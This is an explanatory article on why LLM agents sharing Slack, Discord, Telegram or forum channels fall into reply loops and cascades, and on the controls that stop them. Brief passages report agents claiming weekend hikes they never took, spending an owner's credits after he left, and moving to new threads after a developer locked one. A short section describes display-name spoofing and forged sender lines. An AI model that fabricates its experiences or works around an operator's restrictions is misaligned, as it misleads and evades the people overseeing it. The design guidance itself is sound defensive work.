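# Preventing runaway replies between AI agents that share a channel

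## How a message in a shared channel sets agents to work

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to act as well as write. It can call tools such as a web browser or a command line, read the results and go on to the next step. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an entity powered by a language model that can plan and act towards goals "over multiple iterations". Many people use one agent at a time in a private chat, but companies, researchers and hobbyists also put agents into shared channels, where several agents, and often people, post messages that all or many of them can read. Examples include Slack rooms, Discord rooms, Telegram groups and online forums.

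In a shared channel, one agent's message can start another agent working, and the second agent's answer can start the first one again. This is often intended, because it lets agents split a job by handing work to each other. It can also produce exchanges that nobody asked for, which fill the channel and cost money, since model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes. How these exchanges start and where software can stop them depend on the path a message takes to the agents that answer it.

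### From message to turn

When a person posts a question in a Slack channel with two agents, Slack, which does not run the agents, sends an event to the server behind each app subscribed to messages in that channel. The event is a small structured record of who posted what and where. According to Slack's *The Events API*, the server acknowledges the event, the app's own code decides what to do about it, and the server carries out the decision, which may be to post a message or do nothing. Slack's example is a bot that watches a channel for the day's secret word and, on finding it, posts a reminder to keep the word secret. Discord similarly sends an app events about what happens in the Discord servers that have installed it, according to its *Gateway events*.

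A layer of ordinary software sits between the event and the model. One well-documented example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. Shapira and colleagues ran all six of their agents on it. A turn is one run of an agent, which may end in a message or a tool call, and the event that starts it is its trigger. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the software first checks whether the operator accepts group messages at all, then whether the group and the sender are on the allowlist, and then whether the message mentions the agent. These checks make up turn admission, the decision before the model runs on whether a message may start a turn.

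A message that passes then goes through the stages described in OpenClaw's *Messages*. The software keeps the identifiers of recent messages for 20 minutes, or until it has 5,000, so that a second delivery of the same message does not start a second turn. Slack, for example, resends an event up to three times if the app's server fails to acknowledge it within three seconds. An operator can also have the software wait a second or two and combine a burst of messages from one sender into a single turn. If the agent is already in a turn, the new message is added to that turn by default, but other settings hold it for later or abort the work under way.

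The model receives the message only after this, as part of one long text. The text contains the model's instructions, recent messages from the room labeled as context, and the new message with the sender's name and a note to respond to that message. The platform then posts the model's final text in the room.

The platform treats the first agent's reply like any other message and sends events about it to the other apps in the channel. On Slack, the event described in *bot_message message* includes a `bot_id`, which the receiving software can use to detect that a program wrote the message. Whoever configured the software decides whether it uses that information. The second agent's software then runs its own checks on the reply, and the process repeats.

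### Seeing, being triggered, posting

Operators separately control whether an agent can see a message, whether the message can trigger a turn, and whether the turn can end in a post, though the three are easy to confuse.

Whether an agent sees a message depends first on the platform. According to Discord's *You might not need a privileged intent*, access to a message's text depends on a permission called the Message Content intent. A Slack app can subscribe only to the event described in Slack's *app_mention event*, so that it receives only messages that mention it. Telegram once kept bots from receiving one another's messages at all because, according to its *Bots FAQ*, bots in conversation might get stuck in "unwelcome loops". It has since added a mode, described in Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, that lets bots receive each other's messages under certain conditions.

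The agent's software then determines how much of what the platform delivers reaches the model. By default, OpenClaw's lists of allowed senders control who can start a turn but do not filter the quoted and earlier messages in the prompt. A message from someone who cannot trigger the agent may therefore still reach the model when someone else triggers it.

Only some of the messages in a channel start an agent's turn. By default, OpenClaw uses mention gating in groups, which means a message starts a turn only if it names the agent. OpenClaw's *Configuration* treats the visibility of replies as a separate setting. The software stores messages that don't name the agent as context for a later turn, although the documentation is inconsistent on this point. OpenClaw's *Ambient room events* describes these messages as being dropped before routing, which leaves the agent with no backlog of the room.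 According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, messages from other bots can also stay visible as context "independently of turn admission", meaning whether or not they start a turn.

A turn also doesn't have to end in a post. OpenClaw has a mode in which messages that don't mention the agent still start turns, but nothing appears in the room unless the model calls a tool for sending messages. An operator who turns this mode on and forgets to grant the tool gets an agent that processes every message, at a cost, and can never post. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, is now in public beta and uses different rules. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude receives every reply in a thread it has already joined, even without a mention. At the top level of a channel, it judges from a message's content whether to answer, whereas mention gating only checks for the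 agent's name.

A reply chain is a sequence of messages in which each message triggers the next. At every step, a message must trigger an agent's turn and the agent must post a reply, so blocking either one stops the chain. Hiding a message from an agent stops the chain only if the message would otherwise have triggered a turn.

### Who runs the channel

On a chat platform with independent agents, no single program controls the conversation. Shapira and colleagues put four agents on one Discord server and two on another, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Each agent had its own owner, virtual machine, copy of the surrounding software, and settings. With this setup, configuring one agent carefully does not change the others, and a limit that counts one agent's turns does not track the total across the channel.

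In a framework group chat, one program holds the transcript, calls each model when its turn comes and appends the answer. Because that program starts every turn, it can count them all. OpenClaw does this on a small scale when several of its own agents answer the same incoming message. A coordinator allows at most 4 rounds and 32 turns in total, and stops early if every participant passes. It counts only the turns it starts, so OpenClaw's developers tell operators to leave the other protections on for bot messages that arrive from the platform.

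A forum is slower. Where agents poll one, a timer starts each turn and the agent then fetches whatever is new, so a new comment does not trigger a turn itself. The best-known forum for agents is Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where agents post and comment while people watch. Shapira and colleagues reported 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its opening. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* gives a more conservative count of around 200,000 verified agents, with over 2 million more lurking.

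OpenClaw's timer, the heartbeat, fires every 30 minutes by default. An agent that visited a forum only on its heartbeat would make at most 48 visits a day, so two agents stuck in an argument would take a day to exchange as many replies as they could in minutes on Discord. The slower pace limits the damage from any one pair, but it does little about a post that thousands of agents read. Because of the heartbeat, an agent may also keep posting after its owner has blocked every message trigger.

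### Loops, cascades and livelock

A loop is a chain of replies or delegations that keeps returning to the same agents and has no effective end. Two copies of Slack's secret-word bot will loop if the reminder they post contains the word and each bot reacts to the other's messages, because each reminder then triggers the other bot. Language model agents can loop without a secret word. For example, one agent thanks another by name, and the other replies by name that it was no trouble and asks whether there is anything else. Every message passes a mention check because it names the other agent. Delegation can also loop, when an agent passes a task to a second agent whose instructions send tasks of that kind back to the first.

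In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by AI agents, Science News reports. When he asked the agents about their weekend, several described hikes they could not have taken. After he logged off, they went on planning a company outing until they had used up his $30 of prepaid credits. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents kept a conversation going on Discord for nine days.

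A cascade occurs when one message triggers several agent turns and the messages from those turns trigger more. Suppose five agents share a room without mention gating, and each answers every message except its own. When a person says good morning, all five reply. Each reply triggers the other four agents, which produces 20 more messages, then 80, then 320. The reproduction number, which is the average number of new agent messages that one agent message triggers, is four in this room. Real software would slow this growth somewhat. OpenClaw, for example, feeds new messages into a turn that is already running and so answers several at once.

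In computing, livelock is a state in which the parties keep acting and responding to each other but the task makes no progress. For example, two agents might maintain the same document, one instructed to write dates in the American order and the other in the British. Each corrects the other's dates and reports that it has finished. From outside, this can look like useful work, which makes livelock harder to spot than a cascade.

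Agents can also send unnecessary replies within a limit. After the $30 conversation, Ratliff and his technical adviser gave each agent a fixed number of turns per meeting, and the agents often used them to compliment each other. The cap ended the meetings but did not affect how the agents used their turns.

### Why agents keep answering

Human conversations end because people get bored, tired or hungry, or because both sides understand that a nod is enough of a reply. Ratliff joked that "agents never get meeting fatigue". He also told Science News that getting his agents to stop talking to one another was a huge challenge.

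Chat models tend to answer the messages they receive, partly because developers train them on examples in which a message is followed by a helpful answer. They can also compose a courteous response to any text, including another courteous response. An agent needs a special mechanism to stay silent. OpenClaw reserves the code word `NO_REPLY` for this, and its software posts nothing if that is the whole of the model's final text. If the model adds a full stop, the software treats the word as ordinary text and posts "NO_REPLY." to the channel, where another agent may answer it.

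The surrounding software also favors replying. When an answer is expected and the model returns nothing, OpenClaw treats the empty result as a fault and tries to recover. If that fails, a person who asked gets a short notice that no answer came. This is sensible for one person with one assistant, where silence usually means something has broken, but silence is often the right way to end an exchange between two agents.

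The operator pays for each turn, and the model has no information about the bill unless someone puts the running total into the prompt. Prepaid credit served as a crude budget for Ratliff's agents, which stopped when it ran out.

None of this requires agents with much initiative. Shapira and colleagues report that people triggered most of their agents' actions, and that the agents rarely used timers to pursue a goal unprompted, asking for detailed instructions by default. The researchers acknowledge that faults in the scheduler may partly explain this. Still, an agent that acts only when a message arrives can keep running for days if messages keep arriving, and a second agent of the same sort can supply them.

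### Where the controls act

Telegram advises developers who let bots receive each other's messages that their handling of those messages must "terminate predictably". Four kinds of control help achieve this, and they act at different points on the path. Addressing rules apply first, when a message is delivered or a turn is admitted, and determine which messages may trigger which agents. Where one program runs the conversation, speaker selection picks the agent that takes the next turn. Rate limits and budgets count turns, messages, tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) or money, and hold back further turns once the count reaches a ceiling. The software also checks termination conditions as the conversation proceeds, usually after a turn, and ends the conversation or run when they are met.

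## The arithmetic of reply chains

A simple model shows what determines whether a reply chain dies out by itself or continues until something stops it. Suppose that n agents share a channel, and that each answers any message from another agent with the same probability p, regardless of the content and of what the other agents do. Each message has n − 1 possible respondents, so the reproduction number, R, is (n − 1)p. Real agents are less regular, so the model is a guide to how chains behave and not a forecast for any particular channel.

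Mathematicians call this a branching process. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) applies a closely related model to online posts, where R roughly measures how viral a post is.

### The threshold at one

If each agent message triggers R further messages on average, the average chain has 1 + R + R² + R³ + … messages. When R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R), including the first message. With five agents, each replying to any other agent's message with probability p = 0.2, R is 0.8 and the average chain has 5 messages. About 41% of these chains end at the first message, while a few run to dozens of messages.

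If p rises to 0.3, R becomes 1.2 and the sum has no limit. A chain may now grow without end, or it may die out because all four possible respondents happen to stay silent while it is still short. About 60% of chains in this room die out, and the rest keep growing. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) likewise describes the related process as explosive "with a finite probability" when its equivalent of R is above 1. Testing is therefore unreliable, because an operator who starts three chains in this room has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing all three die out.

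Under mention gating, R depends on how many agents each message names instead of how many are in the room. If replies name 0.5 agents on average, and agents always answer when named, R is 0.5 and the average chain has 2 messages.

Two agents that always answer each other have an R of exactly 1. Each message produces one reply, so the exchange continues indefinitely without growing. If each agent answers only 99% of the time, the exchange eventually ends, but the average chain still has 100 messages. At 95%, the average is 20.

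An operator can estimate R from a channel's log. When R is below 1, it equals the share of events that earlier events triggered, according to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process*. If four in five agent messages are replies to other agents, R is about 0.8.

### What a long chain costs

A model keeps no memory between turns, so the software usually sends it the whole conversation each time. The input includes one earlier message on the second turn and 99 on the hundredth. If messages average L tokens, a chain of N turns uses about L × N(N − 1)/2 input tokens. A chain of 100 turns with 200-token messages uses 990,000 input tokens, although the agents wrote only 20,000. Doubling the chain to 200 turns roughly quadruples the input, to 3.98 million tokens. The agents' instructions and tool definitions add to this at every turn.

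Prompt caching makes the rereading cheaper. The provider keeps its processed version of a text and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. A chat transcript suits caching because new messages go only at the end. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) lists prices for Anthropic's Sonnet model: $3 per million fresh input tokens, $0.30 per million cached tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

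Context trimming reduces the amount of text the model reads each turn by dropping or summarizing old messages. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows that if the software keeps the context to a fixed size, total input grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square. But dropping the oldest message changes the start of the history, so the provider can't reuse the cache and charges full price for what remains. *ReFold* (2026) counts this lost cache as a cost of trimming, along with the extra model calls that write summaries.

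The table applies the Sonnet prices to two agents that exchange 200-token messages. It leaves out instructions, tool calls and any hidden reasoning, and it assumes perfect caching in the second row and no caching in the third.

| What each turn reads | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | $3.27 | $303 |
| Full history, cached | $0.70 | $34 |
| Last 20 messages, no caching | $1.37 | $15 |

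Caching is cheaper for the short chain, and trimming is cheaper for the long one. With caching, ten times as many turns still cost almost fifty times as much, because the discount lowers the price of each token but the total number of tokens processed still grows quadratically. Dropping old messages in large batches instead of one at a time would preserve more of the cache. Real bills also depend on how often the cache works, which *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports varies dramatically between applications. Very long histories can also cost more per token. In the price list that *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) uses, input prices double once a single request exceeds 272,000 tokens, which a chain of 200-token messages would reach after 1,360 messages.

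At the Sonnet prices, the $30 that Ratliff's agents used up would pay for about 310 turns without caching, or about 930 with it.

The formula counts all turns, including those that end without a post. Suppose the models themselves decide whether to answer in the example room, which has five agents and p = 0.2. Each message then starts four turns, of which 0.8 on average end in a post. A chain of 5 messages takes 20 further turns, most of them silent, and a model reads the history in each one. If the software makes the same decision at turn admission, the silent turns never run.

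### What each control changes

Addressing rules lower R by reducing the number of agents a message can trigger. Speaker selection lowers it too. If a program picks exactly one agent after each message, R is 1 regardless of group size, so replies can't cascade. The conversation still continues indefinitely unless the program can also pick nobody or a separate rule ends it.

A rate limit that only delays turns slows the chain but leaves R unchanged. Two agents that always answer each other still post 1,440 messages a day under a combined limit of one message a minute. The delay gives a person time to notice the exchange but doesn't end it.

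Budgets and termination conditions cap N, the length of the chain, whatever R is. Because total input grows with the square of N, ending the 100-turn chain after 20 turns cuts its input from 990,000 tokens to 38,000. The number of turns also varies more than operators might expect. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* reports that a single coding agent took from 7 to 18 turns on the same task with the same settings, and that this variation affected the bill far more than compressing the context did.

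### Measured reply rates

Some evidence on p comes from tests of whether models stay silent when they should in a group chat. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) generated conversations among two to six human speakers and asked models at each turn whether to speak. Although the prompt told the models to stay silent if the conversation was flowing well without them, Llama-3.3-70B spoke at 75% of the turns where it should have stayed silent, GPT-4.1-mini at 44% and GPT-4o-mini at 26%. Qwen3-8B never spoke.

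If these rates are used as values of p, most of the models would be above the threshold in a room of five, where R reaches 1 at p = 0.25. Llama-3.3-70B would have an R of 3. After further training on the researchers' examples, the rates fell to between 4% and 16%, which would lower R to between about 0.15 and 0.65. The trained models also missed about half of the turns where they should have spoken. These are small or older models in synthetic chats with people, so the figures show how widely p can vary but are weak evidence about any current agent.

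In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) studied 34,730 discussions from the first week of Moltbook, where AI agents reply to one another. On average, posts drew 5.57 direct replies, comments on the posts drew 0.153, and replies to those comments drew 0.008. Only 9.6% of comments received any reply, compared with 36.2% in a sample from six technical forums on Reddit. When a comment did receive a reply, the median delay was under five seconds.

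This gives an average R of about 0.13 across all comments. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covered 61 days and 11.25 million comments, of which 6.6% answered another comment. Each of these replies answers exactly one comment, so R is about 0.07. This figure may be lower partly because 0.16% of posts were flooded with comments. These posts held 52.8% of all comments and had almost no nested replies. If they had none, R in the remaining discussions would be about 0.14, close to the first week's figure.

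These rates are far below the threshold, but they don't apply directly to a chat room, where a new message can trigger an agent immediately. Eziz also notes that the site's ranking of posts, its moderation or the agents' schedules could have produced the same pattern.

Eziz used a branching formula to calculate 6.6 comments per discussion, compared with 6.43 observed. This is weak support for the model because the formula's inputs came from the same discussions and, with R so low, direct replies to the post account for most of the total. The model also assumes the same R at every level, but the measured rate fell by a factor of about 19 between the first level of comments and the second.

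Longer observation confirms that discussions on Moltbook mostly grow wider rather than deeper. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site for more than eight months, to October 2026. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, the median depth was 3 levels and few went beyond 7. A discussion with a hundred times as many comments was only about 1.6 times as deep, whereas in a branching process at the threshold it would be ten times as deep.

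But a low R did not keep the volume down. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 33,578 posts. These made up 0.8% of posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of those the researchers had stored. A few accounts had kept posting repetitive comments. A cap on each account's comments would have stopped them, but rules about which replies trigger which agents would not have, because the accounts didn't need anyone to answer.

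### When replies depend on content and on each other

The model holds p fixed, but agents answer some messages far more often than others. In Eziz's data, 10.95% of comments in social and casual communities received a reply, compared with 1.72% in technical ones. Relevance seems to explain much of the variation. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 AI models a prepared message and let them choose when to post it in a replayed human group chat. In 46.4% of cases, the models posted before any participant would have wanted the message. In 92.8% of the justifications the researchers classified, the models gave as a reason that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. They explicitly considered waiting in only 0.14%.

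An average R below 1 can hide topics on which R is above 1. Suppose the five agents answer with probability 0.05 on half of all topics and 0.35 on the other half. Their average p is still 0.2 and their average R is still 0.8, which suggests chains of 5 messages. But on the second half of topics, R is 1.4, and a chain can grow without end. Operators therefore need to test a room on the topics its agents are most likely to reply to.

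Replies also depend on earlier activity. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzed a public wiki where OpenAI's agents had helped one another through a timed test without being asked to cooperate. An agent's chance of writing on a page was close to that page's share of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits. Each new edit put the page back at the top of the list, where more agents would see it. If agents in a channel choose threads the same way, a busy thread will attract more replies than a fixed p predicts.

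Copies of one model are also likely to react alike to the same message. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of language model agents started from similar guesses, copied one another more than human participants did, and quickly lost their diversity. As an extreme case, suppose the four possible respondents in the five-agent room always make the same choice, so that all four answer 20% of the time and none answers the rest of the time. R is still 0.8 and the average chain still has 5 messages. But 80% of chains end with the first message, and those that continue average 21 messages, compared with about 8 when the agents decide independently. A room of identical agents can therefore produce no replies in most tests and still produce much longer chains when one starts.

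## Addressing rules: which messages may trigger an agent

Addressing rules decide whether a message starts an agent's turn. They apply before the model runs, so rejecting a message takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the model's output. A message usually has to pass a filter on the agent's own posts, a filter on other bots, a list of permitted senders and a mention requirement.

### The agent's own messages

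A platform may send an agent events about the agent's own posts. If the agent answered all of them, it would keep replying to itself. The software prevents this by comparing the sender's account identifier with the agent's own and dropping the message if they match. According to OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, the software always drops these messages on Slack, whatever the operator has chosen for other bots.

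The filter blocks posts from only one account, so if an operator runs two agents, or one agent under two accounts, each account's posts pass the other's filter. It also applies only to triggers, so an agent can still read its own earlier posts in the room's history and mistake them for another agent's.

### Other bots' messages

To filter out other bots, the software needs to know whether a program posted the message. Discord provides this in the field `author.bot`, Telegram in `from.is_bot` and Slack in `bot_id`. On Matrix, an open chat network, OpenClaw relies on the operator to list the bot accounts, so it presumably treats an unlisted bot as a person. On WhatsApp, the agent uses its owner's account. If two friends both connect OpenClaw to the same group, neither agent can determine from the sender's identity whether a message came from the other friend or that friend's agent.

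OpenClaw's main setting for bot messages is `allowBots`, which has three values. With `false`, messages from recognized bots never start a turn. With `true`, they follow the same access and mention rules as messages from people. With `"mentions"`, a bot must mention the agent even in a room where people don't have to.

OpenClaw's defaults have become more permissive. According to its documentation in July 2026, operators still had to enable bot messages. OpenClaw now accepts them by default on Discord, Mattermost and Slack, although an explicit `false` stays in force after an update. The documentation lists no such default for Google Chat or Matrix, and its examples turn the setting on for both.

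The old default also blocked some messages from people. A feature request collected in SynapseAI's *trustedWebhooks for Discord* concerns messages that people sent through voice-input tools or iPhone shortcuts. These messages arrived through webhooks, which are web addresses that let an outside program post in a channel. Discord marks webhook posts as coming from a bot, even when a person wrote them, so OpenClaw dropped the messages.

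For bot messages in Slack rooms, OpenClaw also requires either that the room's list of permitted senders name the bot explicitly or that at least one of the agent's listed owners be a member of the room. If the software can't retrieve the membership list, it drops the message. This keeps agents from talking in a room where no owner could see them, but an owner can be a member of a room without reading it.

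Older networks dealt with automatic replies by marking messages rather than their authors. Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early text chat system, has a message type called a notice. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) forbids automatic replies to notices, so two programs that answer only with notices cannot loop. For email, *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) defines a header called `Auto-Submitted`. A vacation responder sets this header to `auto-replied`, and other responders should not answer a message if the header has any value except `no`.

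The IRC and email rules both depend on programs marking their own messages correctly. Chat platforms avoid this weakness when they set the bot field themselves. But everything an agent posts is automatic, so a strict version of either rule would stop agents from working together. The `"mentions"` setting makes an exception for messages addressed to the agent.

### What the platforms deliver

Slack and Discord leave it to each app to filter out bot messages, whereas Telegram filters them before delivery. Telegram used to withhold other bots' messages even from bots that could read everything else in a group, and it still documented this ban in September 2025. It now delivers one bot's group message to another if the message contains a command addressed to the recipient, such as `/status@TargetBot`, or directly replies to one of the recipient's messages.

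Telegram bots can message each other only if at least one of them has Bot-to-Bot Communication Mode enabled, so a bot can receive messages from other bots even if its developer never enabled the mode. In private chats between bots, both must enable it.

According to Telegram, a bot with the mode enabled can also receive group messages from bots that don't address it if it is an administrator of the group and its privacy mode is off. Privacy mode is on by default and, according to Telegram's *Bots*, limits a bot in a group to relevant messages. Operators often turn it off so that an agent can follow the conversation, but this also removes one of the barriers to messages from other bots.

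Telegram also lets people mention a bot in a chat it hasn't joined. According to Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*, this guest bot can read only the message that mentions it and replies to that message.

| Platform | Delivers other bots' messages | Field that identifies a bot | OpenClaw's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Yes, to apps subscribed to the channel's messages | `bot_id` | Accepts them under the mention rules if the bot is listed or an owner is in the room |
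| Discord | Yes, though reading the text may require a permission | `author.bot` | Accepts them under the mention and access rules |
| Telegram | Only under the conditions above | `from.is_bot` | Has no `allowBots` setting and applies the same sender checks as for people |

### The sender

A sender list names the accounts that may start a turn. It is only reliable if it uses identifiers that the platform assigns and users can't change, which usually rules out display names. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), versions of OpenClaw before 2026.5.7 could match a Discord display name against the list, so an attacker could take a permitted user's name and gain that user's access to the agent. The entry rates the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10. GitLab's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* describes the same mistake in an optional OpenClaw plugin for another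 chat service.

OpenClaw now matches by identifier by default. According to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, an operator who still wants to match names has to turn on the `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` setting.

The software must also check that the identifier is genuine. On Slack, OpenClaw treats a user identifier as verified if it arrives over a direct connection to Slack or in a web request that passes Slack's signature check. If another server relays the event, OpenClaw has authenticated only that server, so it treats the sender's identity as merely asserted. It does the same with identifiers taken from message data that an app controls.

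The message text is even weaker evidence of who a message is from. Any participant can write "Alice asked me to pass this on" or add a line that looks like a header with Alice's name. A model may treat such a message as Alice's because it receives the sender's name and the message as parts of the same text. Ordinary code that reads only the platform's sender field is unaffected.

On Telegram, an administrator can post in a group's name, and a post can appear in a channel's name. According to OpenClaw, these messages don't identify a bot as their author, so the software can't recognize them as bot messages. OpenClaw's limit on rapid exchanges between a pair of bots also doesn't apply to two bots that post only as a channel. The ordinary sender and group checks still apply, as does any mention requirement.

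Even with reliable identities, a sender list doesn't prevent loops between agents that are supposed to work together. Two agents that hand tasks back and forth must each permit the other's messages, so any unnecessary reply from one can also trigger the other.

### Mentions

Mention gating is most reliable when it uses the platform's own record of whom a message mentions. On Discord, the sender mentions an account by writing its ID number as `<@USER_ID>`, which the platform displays as a name. OpenClaw also accepts a Slack mention of a user group if the agent belongs to that group.

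Many configurations also check messages for text patterns such as the agent's name. OpenClaw uses these patterns as a fallback, for example where a platform has no mentions for bots. If the operator sets no patterns, OpenClaw derives them from the agent's name or emoji, so an agent named after a common word may start a turn when somebody uses that word in passing. An operator can turn the patterns off in particular rooms without affecting platform mentions. If neither platform mentions nor patterns are available, OpenClaw doesn't enforce the mention requirement.

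Messages to everyone need their own rule. If agents answer Discord's `@everyone` and `@here`, one such message could trigger every agent in the channel, and a reply containing `@everyone` would trigger them all again. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chat bots, doesn't count either as a mention by default, but developers can change this.

Operators can also filter out messages addressed to somebody else. OpenClaw's `ignoreOtherMentions` setting, which is off by default on Slack, drops messages that mention another user but not the agent. On Discord, it also drops replies to other bots unless they explicitly mention the agent. The setting is useful in rooms that don't require a mention, where a question to one agent would otherwise trigger all of them. On Slack, the filter needs the agent's own user ID and lets every message through if it can't get it.

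Messages that fail these filters can still restart an exchange if they stay in the prompt as context. When a person starts a turn, the model may also answer an unanswered question from a blocked bot and mention that bot, which can trigger it. To prevent this, an operator can set `contextVisibility` to `"allowlist"`, which limits the history, quotes and forwarded text in the prompt to those from permitted senders.

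### How replies restart a chain

A mention requirement does nothing to end an exchange if each agent names the one it is answering and always answers when named.

*Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese-language guide to configuring OpenClaw safely on Discord, describes a case of runaway replies. After agents mentioned one another, they began repeating the previous agent's answer and mentioning other agents unprompted. When someone used `@everyone`, the agents mentioned one another endlessly and made the channel unusable. The guide attributes this to a combination of three settings and recommends `allowBots: "mentions"`. According to the guide, if one agent then mentions a second, the second can answer without triggering the first, as long as the answer contains no mention.

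Requiring a mention can fail to prevent runaway replies because a message may count as a mention without naming anyone. OpenClaw treats a reply to one of the agent's messages as an implicit mention on Discord, Slack, Telegram and several other platforms. A second agent that answers with the platform's reply function can therefore trigger the first agent again. Telegram's delivery rules also let direct replies through. Chat SDK, by contrast, counts a reply to the bot on Telegram as a mention only if the developer turns that option on.

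In a Slack thread, OpenClaw can also count a follow-up as a mention if the agent has already posted there. Suppose three agents have all posted in one thread and each answers every message that counts as a mention. A new post from any of them triggers the other two, so the reproduction number is 2 even though every agent requires a mention. Operators can set `requireMentionInBotThreads` to `true` to require an explicit mention, but the setting applies only to threads that the agent started.

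Tool results can cause extra posts too. When a model posts through a messaging tool, the software gives it a result such as "message sent" as new input. The model may respond with "I've posted the update." If the software posts final text automatically, as OpenClaw does by default in groups, this confirmation may appear in the channel as a second message, and any mention in it can trigger another agent. If the software instead queued the result as a new incoming message, every post would start another turn. Addressing rules don't filter tool results, because these never pass through the channel. Requiring all visible posts to go through the tool prevents the second message by keeping the model's final text private.

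An agent's prompt can include an instruction to stay silent unless somebody mentions it, but the model processes this instruction only after its turn has started. The software may then publish whatever the model generates, which may be a message explaining that it isn't going to post.

### A team of agents on Discord

*It turns out the hardest part of live multi-agent dev teams*, a developer's account of an experiment, shows how disruptive such announcements can be. The developer put seven agents in one Discord channel, one each for planning, requirements, design, implementation, verification, release and maintenance. They ran on Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, and their task was to build a memory system for AI agents.

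Every message made the other agents stop work to decide whether to respond, and several posted their reasoning. Within minutes, they were mostly discussing whether to talk. Some recognized the problem and asked the developer to lock the thread. When the developer did, the agents continued in the main channel or opened new threads.

The developer first wrote a rule into each agent's profile that it should never respond unless another participant mentioned it, and assigned the planning agent to enforce this. The rule made things much worse because agents announced that they were staying silent since nobody had mentioned them. The planning agent reprimanded them, they apologized, and the other agents again announced that they were staying silent.

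The developer then changed the Hermes connector to forward a message only to the agents mentioned in it. Agents stopped interrupting one another over messages meant for others, and the team could make progress. But the agents also began to police the rule. When two agents were asked a question, one would answer and then comment on the other's slowness or congratulate itself on following the rule. Sometimes the planning agent mentioned an offender to reprimand it, which started another turn.

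The developer withdrew the proposed change to Hermes, concluding that agents would need much more than this to share threads productively. The account is informal and gives no message counts, so it is unclear how much the filter reduced the noise. The filter also wasn't tested alone, because the agents still had instructions about the mention rule, and the developer attributes the policing to those instructions. An obvious next test is to keep the filter and delete the instructions. OpenClaw's developers similarly advise operators not to repeat the software's instructions about silent replies in an agent's own files.

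The developer blamed Hermes's default of acting on any new message. Nous Research now documents a stricter arrangement, in which mention rules apply in threads unless the operator has marked the thread or its channel for free responses.

### Messages that agents miss

Strict addressing also makes agents miss messages they should act on. If a testing agent posts "the new version is failing" without mentioning the release agent, mention gating prevents the release agent from starting a rollback. Setting `allowBots` to `false` prevents the rollback even if the testing agent mentions the release agent. The sender may not be able to tell whether the other agent is busy or never received the message, and may post it again.

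Models can also get the form of a mention wrong. *Discord 配置经验总结(OpenClaw 多 Agent)* (2026), notes from someone running several OpenClaw agents, warns that a name typed as plain text, such as "@architect", often doesn't appear in Discord's list of mentions and so doesn't trigger the agent. It recommends giving agents the numeric form, but even this may not be enough. In *Help Request* (January 2026), a user reported that a bot's mentions of an agent in Discord threads started no turn and left nothing in the logs, although the user's own messages in the same threads worked. The cause remained unclear.

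A small configuration change can stop an agent from replying in many channels at once. On Discord, OpenClaw by default lets an agent work in every channel it can see on a permitted server. Once the operator adds settings for one channel, OpenClaw rejects messages in every channel without its own entry, unless the operator also adds a wildcard entry.

One compromise is to let a single agent listen to everything while the others require a mention. In OpenClaw, the operator can set just one agent to process unaddressed messages but post only through the messaging tool. An unaddressed message from another agent then triggers at most one turn, and the listening agent can mention another agent when something needs attention. The operator pays for a turn on much of the room's chatter, and the model has to recognize which messages matter. The listening agent can still miss some of those messages,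 because when its queue fills up, OpenClaw discards unaddressed messages before direct requests.

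## Routing: choosing who speaks next

Addressing rules apply to each agent separately, so they can let several agents reply to the same message. Routing instead picks one agent from the whole group to take the next turn. This requires software that can control when each agent takes a turn, so routing suits a group chat run by an agent framework better than a Discord server where each agent has a different owner.

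### A manager that picks one speaker

In AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for teams of agents, a model can choose each speaker. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* describes the procedure. The software gives the model the conversation so far and each agent's name and description, and the model picks one agent. The software calls that agent, sends its message to all the others and checks whether the conversation should end. If not, the model chooses again.

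The manager doesn't have to be a model. AG2, a project that continues AutoGen's original code, also offers manual selection, random selection and round-robin, in which the agents speak in a fixed rotation. Round-robin needs no model call to choose a speaker, but it gives turns to agents that have nothing to add. A model can skip those agents, but it sometimes names no agent or several. According to Microsoft, the original AutoGen then queries the model again, up to two times by default. Developers can also write their own selection function, which Microsoft recommends when the selection prompt would need several conditions for each agent.

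Because the manager picks one agent at a time, replies can't cascade, but they can still continue forever. By default, AutoGen doesn't select the same agent twice in a row unless no other agent is available. This keeps one agent from taking every turn, but two agents can still alternate indefinitely, and in a group of two they have to alternate. Microsoft's example therefore also caps the conversation at 25 messages.

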